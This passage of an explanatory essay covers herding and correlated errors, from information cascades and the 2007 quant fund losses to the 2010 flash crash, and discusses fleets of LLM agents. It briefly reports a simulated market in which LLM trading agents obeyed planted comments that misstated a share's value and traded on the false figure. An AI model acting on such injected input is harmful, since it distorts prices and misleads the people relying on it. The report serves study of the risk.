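# Herding by automated traders and pricing software, and what it implies for fleets of AI agents

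## What is herding, and why do errors that many agents share not cancel out?

Programs with different owners can do the same thing at the same time without anyone arranging it. When an accident closes a motorway, the navigation apps in several thousand cars receive the same closure notice, and each works out the fastest way round. Many of them choose the same side street, which would be a good route for any one car but jams when so many take it.

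Computer-run investment funds lost money together in August 2007. US share prices collapsed and recovered within one afternoon in the flash crash of May 2010. American landlords who set rents with software from one company, RealPage, have been accused of raising rents together. People tend to call all of these herding, but economists use the word in several senses. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes this in its review of thirty years of research. In the strict sense, herding means setting aside one's own information to copy what others do. In the looser sense, it covers any similar behaviour, whatever the cause. The strict sense is more useful because a measure that stops people from copying each other has no effect on people who act alike without copying.

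### Four causes of like behaviour

The side street could have filled in four ways. Drivers may have copied one another. Someone whose own map showed a better road saw the cars ahead turn off, assumed their drivers knew something, and turned too. This is herding in the strict sense. Each driver may instead have reacted to the closure notice and ignored the others, which is a common-signal response. Or most of the drivers may have used the same app, so that one company's route calculation caused nearly all the turns. That company is a shared vendor, an outside supplier whose software, model or data makes or shapes the decisions of many separate users. Finally, the drivers may have agreed by phone to go that way together, which is deliberate coordination.

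All four look the same from a bridge over the street. Research on financial markets had the same problem. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), empirical studies had treated clusters of similar trades as herding, although a public announcement to which everyone reacts would produce the same clusters. Economists call this reaction to shared news "spurious" herding. It can be efficient, because many people ought to buy when the news is good.

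We can tell the causes apart by asking what drivers would have done under different conditions. If they couldn't see the cars ahead, a driver who was copying would take the better road, while a driver who was reacting to the notice would still turn off. If the app were replaced with a competitor's, only the shared-vendor jam would thin out, assuming the competitor calculates differently, which is uncertain when rival products use the same map data. A program that receives no information about other programs' actions therefore cannot herd in the strict sense, however closely its behaviour matches theirs.

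These causes can also combine. A vendor's software may pass on a common signal, and copying may begin with a few people who all reacted to the same news. It is still useful to identify the main cause in each case.

### How rational people come to ignore what they know

Two papers from 1992 showed that copying others can be the best thing for each person to do. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each of 100 people also has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the hints favour B. The person whose hint favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's hint favours B, but she can infer the first person's hint from the choice of A, and the two hints cancel out. She is left with the 51% chance, so she goes to A as well. She would have chosen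 A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing new from her choice and reasons as she did. All 100 people eat at A, though their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave the phenomenon its common name, the informational cascade. It occurs when someone who has seen what others did finds it best to do the same, regardless of their own information.

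Their model can be worked through by hand. Suppose shopkeepers decide in turn whether to stock a new product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal, such as a trusted customer's opinion, that is right two times in three. Each can also see what earlier shopkeepers did, but not why.

Ann goes first and has only her signal, so she follows it. Say it is favourable and she stocks the product.

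Bob sees this and can infer Ann's signal. If his own is favourable too, he stocks. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, the chances are back to one half, and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that both Ann and Bob have stocked the product. If the product is good, the probability that Ann's signal was favourable and she stocked it is 2/3. The probability that Bob then stocked it too is 5/6, which is the sum of 2/3 for a favourable signal and 1/6 for an unfavourable signal followed by a coin toss in favour of stocking. The probability that both stocked a good product is therefore 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. For a bad product, the same steps give 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Both stocking it is two and a half times as likely if the product is good, so before Carol consults her own signal, the chance that it is good is 5/7, or 71%. If her signal is unfavourable, it halves the odds from 5 to 2 down to 5 to 4.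 The product is still good with probability 5/9, about 56%, so she should stock it.

Carol is the first to rationally ignore her own signal. She would have stocked the product whatever her signal was, so Dan, the next shopkeeper, learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same odds she did, and so does everyone after him.

If Bob had gone against Ann, Carol would have known that their signals were opposed, and she would have been in the same position as Ann. With signals of this quality, only two pairs in nine avoid starting a cascade, and the chance that ten shopkeepers choose without starting one is about one in 1,800.

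A cascade in this example settles on the right choice 71% of the time, against 67% for a shopkeeper who consults nobody. Adding a thousand more shopkeepers, each with their own signal, does not raise the figure. A majority vote among eleven shopkeepers who reported their signals honestly would be right about 88% of the time. Banerjee calls the loss a herd externality, because each person who joins the crowd withholds information that would have helped those who choose later. He shows that people might agree beforehand to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. Cascades would also be right more often, 80% of the time, if Bob always followed his own signal when the evidence was balanced, because Carol would then see two genuine signals.

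Cascades are also brittle. Suppose that, long after Carol, a magazine publishes an unfavourable test exactly as reliable as one shopkeeper's signal. The odds fall to 5 to 4, so the next shopkeeper with an unfavourable signal has odds of 5 to 8 and declines. One modest piece of news can thus end a very long run of identical choices. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that rests on punishing deviants or on a direct advantage in doing as others do, which grows stronger the longer it lasts.

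The model requires a coarse choice. If Carol could order any quantity and adjusted her order slightly with every change in her belief, her order would reveal something about her signal and learning would continue. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues discusses this at length. The model also can't be applied directly to a financial market, where the price moves as people buy and so reveals some of their information to everyone. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* surveys theoretical work that finds mechanisms that can still produce cascades under these conditions.

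Real people don't always reason like Carol either. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had subjects guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from, and paid them for correct guesses. Rational cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses agreed. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether subjects reached cascades by weighing the evidence properly, and found little sign that they did. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. The 1992 theory therefore establishes that copying can be rational and still go wrong, but how much copying there is in a given population, human or artificial, has to be measured.

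### Some terms from markets, and what an AI agent is

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity, either at the best price available or only at a stated price or better. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Market makers provide part of it. These are firms that stand ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference. If everybody wants to sell at once, a market maker accumulates stock that nobody will buy, so it lowers its prices or withdraws from the market.

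Leverage means investing borrowed money on top of one's own. A fund with $10 million of its own and $40 million of loans holds $50 million of shares. When the shares fall 10%, it loses $5 million, half of its own money. If its lenders insist on the old ratio of five dollars of shares to one of its own, it can now hold only $25 million of shares, so it must sell $20 million worth while the price is falling. A crowded trade is a position held by so many similar investors that they cannot all leave it without moving the price against themselves. Leverage and crowding are dangerous together because one fund's forced sale lowers the price of what the others hold and may force them to sell too. This is a feedback loop, in which agents' actions change the signal they react to next.

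A large language model, or LLM, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses and carries out actions, such as trades, purchases or code changes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) likewise distinguishes models that only emit predictions from models that take consequential actions. A fleet is many AI agents running at once, for one owner or many, on the same or similar models and inputs. When the agents share a model vendor, a bad update can reach all of them at the same time, which is one of the cases that Nagaraj and Lee consider.

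### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

People often trust large groups of decision makers because they expect individual mistakes to cancel out. Some traders value a share too high and others too low, and the average comes out about right. Mistakes cancel this way if they are unrelated, but otherwise they cancel only partly.

Take N agents, each of whom estimates the same quantity. Let s² be the variance of one agent's error, that is, its average squared distance from the usual error, so that s is the size of a typical mistake. Let r be the mean correlation between the errors of two agents: 0 if one agent's error gives no hint of another's, 1 if all the errors rise and fall in lockstep. The sum of the N errors has a variance made up of N terms of s², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², one for each agent paired with each other agent. To pass from the sum to the average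 one divides by N², which gives

variance of the average error = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

The term (1 − r)·s²/N comes from errors specific to each agent, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The term r·s², the correlation floor, comes from errors that the agents share, so adding more agents does not reduce it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the basis of its study of LLM agents as traders. For the seven models compared there, the floor was roughly half the variance of a single model.

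The same fact takes a handier form as the effective number of independent agents: how many unrelated agents would average out errors as well as the actual, correlated group does. Unrelated agents would have an average error with variance s² divided by their number, so one divides s² by the variance above and obtains

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

For 1,000 agents with r = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, so averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging 9.9 independent agents. If each agent's valuation of a share is typically off by $10, the average of 1,000 unrelated valuations is typically off by 32 cents, but with r = 0.1 it is off by $3.18. Using a million agents would not noticeably reduce this error, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

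| Mean correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for the average loss in the worst outcomes, which matters more to a bank supervisor than the variance does. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrations, so it supports the claim that a floor exists but doesn't establish how large it is.

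The formula is indifferent to where r comes from. Cascades, common signals, a shared vendor and a secret agreement can all produce r = 0.1, and the effective number comes out the same. For the remedy the source matters a good deal. Ross and colleagues split each agent's error into a part shared by all agents on the same family of models, a part shared by everyone because they face the same circumstances, and a part of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that these make up 30%, 10% and 60% of the variance. If all the agents run on one family, r is 0.4 and the effective number cannot pass 2.5. If every agent runs on a different family, r falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to 10. There it stops: no further variety of vendors touches the part that comes from common circumstances. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, this part came mostly from something quite mundane. All the agents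 started with the same cash and shares, and so they ran into their limits at about the same time. (The split also supposes that the quirks of different model families are unrelated, which measurements of actual models give some reason to doubt.)

The formula does not capture a constant error that all agents share. If every agent always overvalues every share by $5, the error adds nothing to the variance because it does not vary, but the full $5 remains in the average. Agents can therefore share a fault even when their measured correlation is low.

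### When agreement helps and when it does harm

Similarity between agents is not bad in itself. Competent doctors, for example, agree about most broken arms. If the shared judgement is right, agreement gets more people to the right action sooner, and variety for its own sake would only add mistakes.

In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that LLM agents can bring a share's price closer to its true value or push it further away. The market had one share, a market maker and some traders who bought and sold at random. The price tracked the true value more closely as LLM agents with a roughly accurate signal of that value replaced more of the random traders. Then the researchers gave every agent, in every round, eight comments which all claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only LLM agents trading, the price strayed from the true value five to seven times as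 far as it did with random traders alone. A shared error can distort the price whatever its cause, but this experiment is closer to a test of obedience to a bad common input than to a test of judgement, because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure.

Agents that behave alike can do harm by sharing an error or by all needing the same limited resource. The side street is an example of the second, since no app was mistaken about the route but the cars all needed the same few metres of road. Markets have similar limits. Suppose 1,000 traders each buy or sell one share, with equal chances. If their choices are unrelated, purchases and sales nearly match, and the surplus on one side is typically about 32 shares, which a market maker can absorb. If the correlation between any two traders' choices is 0.1, the typical surplus is about 318 shares, even if every trader has a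 good reason for the trade. If heavy selling then pushes the price down, anyone who holds the same shares with borrowed money may have to sell as well, whatever they believe the shares are worth.

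## Why did quantitative funds lose money together in August 2007?

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States reported record losses. Hedge funds are private investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people, that may borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. Almost all the losers were "quants", funds whose computers pick shares by rule. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month to date. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of moves of 25 standard deviations, or 25 times the size of a typical day's move, several days in a row. The American share market as a whole rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, while these funds were losing money fast.

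### How funds that never spoke came to hold the same shares

The funds that lost the most were market-neutral. Such a fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. Selling short means borrowing a share and selling it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price before returning it. If the whole market falls by a tenth, the fund loses on the shares it owns and gains about as much on its short positions. Its profit therefore depends on picking the right shares for each side.

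Quants make these picks by ranking hundreds or thousands of companies on patterns in past returns. Shares that look cheap against the company's accounts have tended to beat expensive ones. Shares that did well over the past six months have tended to keep doing well, while very recent jumps and drops have tended to reverse. These patterns were well known, and any firm could buy the price histories and find them, so Khandani and Lo expect funds with similar methods to make similar bets more often than not. Many quants also used risk models from the same suppliers, including MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT. These models estimate which shares move together, and funds use them to decide how much of each to hold, so two funds that disagreed about particular companies could still end up exposed to the same risks.

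In the terms used earlier, this was a common-signal response, and shared vendors contributed to it. The funds did not need to copy each other, and copying would have been hard because they kept their positions secret. The secrecy also meant that no fund knew how many others held a similar portfolio.

Funds had been crowding into the same trades for more than a decade. In the hedge-fund database that Khandani and Lo used, the average share-trading fund grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. As funds put more money into trading on the same small price differences, those differences shrank. A simple strategy that Khandani and Lo tested earned an average of 0.57% a day before trading costs in 1998, but only 0.15% in 2006.

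Managers whose investors expected the old returns could borrow more. A market-neutral fund's leverage is the total value of its long and short positions divided by the fund's own money. A fund with $25 million of its own that holds $100 million of shares and is short another $100 million has leverage of 8 to 1. Khandani and Lo calculate that their strategy needed leverage of 2 to 1 in 1998 and almost 8 to 1 in 2006 to earn the same return. Crowding thus gave funds a reason to borrow more, and the borrowing made a crowded trade more dangerous.

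### Reconstructing the week from prices

Since outsiders could not see the funds' positions, Khandani and Lo invented a fund and calculated what would have happened to it. Each day it buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners, a "contrarian" strategy that economists had described in 1990. The amount it holds of share i on day t is

weight of share i = −(1/N) × (return of i on day t − 1 − average return of all shares on day t − 1)

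where N is the number of shares. A share that beat the average gets a negative weight, which means a short position, and the weights always add up to zero. Suppose there are three shares, and yesterday A fell 2%, B did not move and C rose 5%. The average is a rise of 1%, so A fell short of it by 3 points, B by 1, and C beat it by 4. For every $100 on each side, the fund buys $75 of A and $25 of B and sells $100 of C short. If A rises 1% today, B stays put and C falls 1%, it makes $1.75.

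The strategy earns money when prices bounce back and loses it when they keep moving in the same direction. Selling a big portfolio over several days keeps pushing prices in one direction, so losses in the invented fund can be a sign of such selling. The strategy also resembles market making, because it buys what others are eager to sell.

Khandani and Lo applied it to 3,724 American shares. The daily results are below, with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for comparison.

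| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Contrarian strategy | Same strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Monday looks harmless in a second paper by Khandani and Lo (2008), also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, which covers the same days using records of individual trades. They built five portfolios from the 1,500 companies in a broader S&P index. Each bought the top tenth of companies on one measure and sold the bottom tenth short. Three of the measures compared a company's price with its book value, earnings or cash flow, and the other two ranked companies by recent growth in price or earnings. They also ran a fast version of the contrarian strategy, which took new positions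 every five minutes.

They found two bursts of selling. The first began at about 10:45 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August, when the portfolios based on book value and earnings suddenly dropped while the other three gained a little. It ended by 11:30. The second began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1 p.m. It hit financial companies hardest, and it was strong enough that the five-minute strategy lost money that day in all five groups of shares. Somebody was probably liquidating a large quantitative portfolio, but the trade records don't identify the seller.

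The selling appears to have continued through Tuesday. On Wednesday the losses became widespread, and the five-minute strategy lost money on small, medium and large companies and in every industry the researchers examined. Its average trade lost 0.19%, compared with a gain of 0.05% a week earlier. The daily strategy lost about as much on Thursday as on Wednesday, bringing its three-day loss to 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility. It recovered most of this loss on Friday.

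The rebound helped funds less if they had already cut their positions. A fund that began Monday with $100 and kept its leverage at 8 to 1 all week would have finished with about $94.50. If it had cut its leverage in half on Thursday night, it would have finished with about $85.40, because it would have received only half of Friday's gain. Many funds did cut their positions that week, some by choice and others because lenders or risk limits forced them to.

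### How one sale could set off others

Khandani and Lo call their explanation the unwind hypothesis. It begins with losses on American mortgages. In early August, some managers finished valuing their portfolios for the end of July and saw how bad the month had been. A fund that traded both mortgages and shares, or a bank's own trading desk, then needed cash or wanted less risk. Mortgage investments were hard to sell, so it sold its shares.

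To close a market-neutral portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has sold short. If it does this quickly and in bulk, the prices of the first group fall and those of the second rise, so everyone with similar positions loses on both sides. These losses don't depend on whether the strategy was any good. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with an imaginary fund that owns every share with an odd identification number and is short every share with an even one. If several large funds held this portfolio and one had to close it in a hurry, the others would lose money, even though the identification numbers have nothing to do with what the companies are worth.

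Borrowing turns such losses into further sales, as with the fund in the earlier example, which had leverage of 5. At 8 the effect is stronger. Leave short positions aside, and take a fund with 10 of its own money and 80 of shares. If the shares fall 3%, it loses 2.4 and has 7.6 of its own left. To get back to 8 it may hold only 60.8 of its remaining 77.6, so it must sell 16.8. A 3% fall in price has made it sell more than a fifth of its shares. If everyone's sales together push the price down by another 2%, it loses a further 1.2 and has to sell another 8.5. (A market-neutral fund has it slightly worse. With 40 on each side and a 3% move against both, it must cut 19.2, because short positions grow as they lose money.)

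In general, a fund with leverage L that wants to restore its ratio must sell L − 1 times what it has just lost. Suppose, to simplify, that when the crowd sells 1% of what it holds, the price drops by c%. A fall of x% then leads to

next fall = c × (L − 1) × x

and the spiral dies out only if c × (L − 1) is less than 1. At leverage of 2, c can be anything below 1. At leverage of 8, it has to stay below one seventh. A small group of funds can sell everything without moving the price much, which keeps c low, but c rises as the crowd grows relative to the other buyers in the market.

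It also rises if the usual buyers leave, and Khandani and Lo think this happened on Wednesday 8 August. By 2007 much of the market making in American shares came from hedge funds that traded at high speed. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, they had no duty to keep trading. They had lost money on Monday and Tuesday by buying shares that continued to fall, and many apparently stopped. (High-frequency traders also pulled back in the flash crash of 2010.) Funds that stayed could have earned a large return, since contrarian positions based on Wednesday's price moves gained 8.2% without extra leverage if held for five days.

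These losses did not require any manager to make a mistake. Khandani and Lo call the cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous" because each manager reduced risk sensibly, but all of them did it at once. Managers could not easily have prevented the losses by agreeing beforehand to borrow less, because anyone who broke the agreement would have earned more than the others in every ordinary month while keeping most of the safety that the others' restraint provided.

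The selling was mostly not herding in the strict sense, because managers did not have to change their view of the shares to sell them. A manager who sold on Thursday may have thought the shares were cheaper than ever but had to meet a lender's demands or stay within a risk limit. Some managers may have sold because they took the falling prices as a sign that others knew something, which would count as herding, but we can't determine how many did from prices alone.

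### How good is the evidence?

Prices, trading volumes and the losses that some funds reported are on record. Who sold first, why they sold, how much funds had borrowed and whether market makers pulled back are matters of inference, and Khandani and Lo ask readers of both papers to be sceptical. They calculated the 8 to 1 figure as the leverage their invented fund would have needed, although they report that quantitative funds commonly used between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1.

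A loss in the contrarian strategy shows only that prices kept moving in the same direction, and news may have been the cause. The recovery is the best reason to doubt that explanation, because prices would be expected to return within days if they fell because somebody needed cash, but not if the companies were worth less. Friday's gain in the table is imperfect evidence of a recovery, because the strategy picks new positions every day and so does not track what a fund already held. The second paper's five portfolios are better evidence because they kept the same shares all month. They recovered nearly all of the week's losses on Friday, and by Monday's close each was within 2% of its value on Wednesday morning.

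Trading volumes were also consistent with funds buying and selling whole quantitative portfolios. Khandani and Lo tested how well companies' ranks on the five measures explained differences in how heavily their shares traded. The ranks explained more than 10% of those differences in early August, but had never explained as much as 5% before July.

They also found that a trade of a given size had begun to move the price further well before 6 August. By their estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. That comparison depends heavily on a logarithm in their formula, so I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

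The contrarian strategy that lost money in August 2007 was barely affected in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after losses on bonds. Its rule had not changed by 2007, but far more money was invested in strategies of this kind, with more leverage, and more funds held both bonds and shares. This makes it hard to blame the 2007 losses on a fault in the algorithm.

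The broad index hardly showed the event because a market-neutral fund that closes down sells about as much as it buys, so the effects on an average of all shares roughly cancel. The index did fall almost 3% on Thursday. Khandani and Lo suspect that ordinary share funds were reducing risk by then, but the French bank BNP Paribas had also just frozen withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds, so Thursday's fall is little evidence for or against the quantitative funds' trades having moved the index.

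The explanation of how the losses began is the weakest part of the account, and it changed between the two papers. In the first, the researchers favoured a sudden forced liquidation on 7 and 8 August. In the second, funds had been selling since July, and the crash came when the selling sped up and market makers left. Both papers allow that several managers may instead have independently decided to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same shares. In the first paper, the researchers wrote that some professionals knew the answer to the question in its title. They withdrew this a year later because they had come to think that even people inside the funds might not have seen the wider picture.

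Later work has not settled the question. MSCI's *Fast-moving Markets* states as fact that mortgage losses led multi-strategy funds to sell shares, but MSCI supplied one of the shared risk models and has an interest in explaining the episode. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) compares the episode to the rush out of a crowded theatre and analyses why people crowd into trades and why they run. It offers a theory of the same mechanism but does not test whether that mechanism operated in August 2007. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) uses hedge funds' reported holdings and finds that their purchases were unusually alike at the end of September 2007. It treats the August losses as the event that synchronised those purchases. The August sales don't appear in the data, probably because the funds reported their holdings almost two months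 later.

There is no record of each forced sale in 2007, but some cryptocurrency exchanges now keep one. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) examines seven crashes that involved forced sales, including the record crash of October 2025. It describes the branching as subcritical, which means that each forced sale set off fewer than one further forced sale on average. In the formula above, this means c × (L − 1) is below 1. Such a chain makes the first shock larger but runs out by itself. The losses of 2007 stopped within a week, which is consistent with a subcritical chain, though new buyers could also have stopped them.

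### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. Many pension funds had bought portfolio insurance, a trading programme that sold index futures whenever the market fell, to limit the fund's losses. Index futures are contracts whose value follows the whole market. The sales could make the market fall further, which would trigger more sales.

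The 1987 programmes sold when prices fell as part of their strategy, so the feedback loop didn't need a lender to force sales. The contrarian rule of 2007 buys what has fallen, and funds sold into falling prices only when they had to reduce their positions. The 1987 programmes also all sold the market as a whole, so the damage appeared in the index immediately.

Khandani and Lo cite a 1990 model by Gennotte and Leland in which such hedging makes crashes more likely, because other investors cannot tell whether a large seller is following a rule or knows bad news, and so offer less. One remedy is "sunshine trading", in which the seller announces the sale in advance to make clear that it is not based on secret information. A fund in trouble would be reluctant to do this, because rivals could sell first and buy back after the fund's own sales had driven the price down.

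### Did it happen again in 2025?

Quantitative funds have had other periods of losses, and quants did not start all of them. According to *Quant Bust 2020* (2020), ordinary investors who held shares outright began the selling that year. Market-neutral funds then also sold, which made the losses worse. As in 2007, the contrarian strategies bought shares that kept falling.

At first sight, the losses of summer 2025 look more like those of 2007. From June to late July, quantitative share funds lost an estimated 4.2%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). American shares rose by about 8% over the same period, and managers who picked shares by judgement had no similar losses. The shares that many funds had sold short did especially well. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025), also citing Goldman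 Sachs, reported that the funds lost money while trying to leave crowded trades, especially short positions. To close a short position, a fund must buy the share, which pushes up its price and causes losses for everyone else who is short.

MSCI, like Khandani and Lo, had no access to the funds' positions and worked from prices. Among the companies that investors had shorted most heavily, those with volatile prices rose more than MSCI's model predicted from heavy shorting and volatility separately, so a fund that was short these companies lost more than its risk model would have led it to expect. MSCI also measured how closely shares at the extremes of each ranking moved together, after removing the effect of the market and some other common influences. For several rankings the correlation fell during the summer, as it should if funds are giving up a shared position. MSCI claims only that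 its explanation is plausible. It also sells crowding scores, so it has a commercial reason to find crowding.

The crowding therefore probably recurred in 2025, but there is little sign of the spiral. In 2007 the simulated fund lost a quarter of its money in three days. In 2025 losses were small each day and continued for about two months, and none of these reports describes a wave of forced sales or a retreat by market makers. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reported that funds recovered around 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month, a much weaker rebound than that of 10 August 2007. If their lenders let them, funds can leave a crowded trade slowly and limit the damage to a summer of poor returns.

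Quantitative funds lost money again that October. Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds* reported a loss of only 1.7% for the average quantitative share fund, but about 15% in ten days for one large fund run by Renaissance Technologies. Losses can vary widely around the average when funds differ in what they hold and how much they borrow.

Human investors can also crowd into the same trades. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reported that in early July 2026 quantitative funds lost a quarter of the year's gains in crowded trades, and human stock-pickers lost 2.2% in technology shares that many of them held. Later that month, the stock-pickers did far worse than the quantitative funds. According to Hedgeweek's *Asia long-short hedge funds on course for worst monthly losses, says Goldman*, funds that chose Asian shares by judgement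 were down 18.6% on average by 28 July because they had all bought companies linked to artificial intelligence and were now trying to sell them.

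## Was the flash crash of May 2010 a case of herding?

The share index fell sharply in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, whereas it had hardly moved in August 2007, when quantitative funds lost money for three days. American shares had been falling slowly for most of the day. Soon after 2:40 p.m. in New York, they dropped so fast that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, lost about 1,000 points in minutes. By a little after three o'clock, most prices were back near their earlier level.

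The official account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. It describes two shortages of buyers, the first in futures on the whole market and the second, minutes later, in individual shares.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

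The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only electronically. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against a fall without selling their shares.

Investors were already nervous before the crash because they feared that a European government would default. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the regulators' report, the Dow was down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

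At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its order was 50% larger than all the waiting buy orders combined. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such programs can also take account of price and time, but according to Financial Planning, the trader picked this one from a menu.

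The first buyers included high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. Because the E-mini was now slightly cheap, arbitrageurs bought it and sold the shares in the index, or sold SPY, a fund that holds those shares and trades like a share. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to the share market in New York.

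The high-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the fund's program for the same buyers. The E-mini fell about 3% in those minutes, and SPY fell with it.

Then the high-frequency traders began selling to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, about half of the total volume, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. The price fell another 1.7% between 2:45:13 and 2:45:28, by which time the waiting buy orders were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

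At that moment the exchange's computer stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was programmed to do this when a run of automatic orders threatened to push the price outside a set range of 6 index points, roughly half a percent, in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it did every morning. After 2:45:33 the price steadied and soon began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate in *The Flash Crash* that the E-mini fell 5.1% between 2:32 and the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it, which more than made up the loss.

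### How a program can mistake resale for demand

A rule that ties selling to volume makes sense on most days. A busy market can usually absorb more, so the program sells quickly when there are many buyers and slows down when there are few. The rule fails if volume rises for a reason other than more buyers.

If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. Now suppose that traders who don't want to keep the contracts they have bought pass them among themselves, doubling the volume to 20,000. The program then sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have arrived. Its sales give the traders more contracts to get rid of, so they trade even more, and the program sells more in response. Volume drives this feedback loop, whereas losses drove the loop of forced sales in 2007.

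How strong is it? Let B be the volume that would trade each minute without the program, and suppose that every contract the program sells changes hands another m times within the minute. Then

next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × this minute's volume

If nobody resells the contracts, m is 0 and the program adds about a tenth to the market's volume. If traders resell each contract five times, volume settles at about 2.2 times B. Volume grows without limit only if 0.09 × (1 + m) reaches 1, which would require traders to resell each contract about ten times within a minute. That seems like a lot, but traders who deal several times a second could manage it.

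The figures from the day suggest that the program contributed less to the loop than its instructions imply. High-frequency traders traded almost 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so the whole market must have traded some 420,000. The program's target of nine percent would have been about 38,000. Yet it sold only about 35,000 in the entire thirteen and a half minutes before the pause, so it must have fallen behind. It may have done so because it sometimes posted offers and waited for buyers instead of selling to existing bidders. According to a footnote in the official report, cited by Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticises high-frequency trading, the program sold about 18,000 of the 35,000 contracts to existing bidders and the other 17,000 through posted offers.

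Other investors were selling as well. FOW reports that all those who sold to reduce their holdings, rather than to trade in and out, sold about 80,000 contracts net over the same period. The fund's program accounts for less than half of this. Investors who bought to hold took about 50,000, which left around 30,000 for traders who did not mean to keep them.

### What the high-frequency traders did differently, which was very little

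Khandani and Lo had to infer from prices what funds did in 2007, but for 2010 there is a record of who traded. Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's records of every trade in the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, during stock-market hours and shortly afterwards. For each trade, the records give the buyer's and seller's accounts, the time to the second, and which of them accepted an order that was already waiting.

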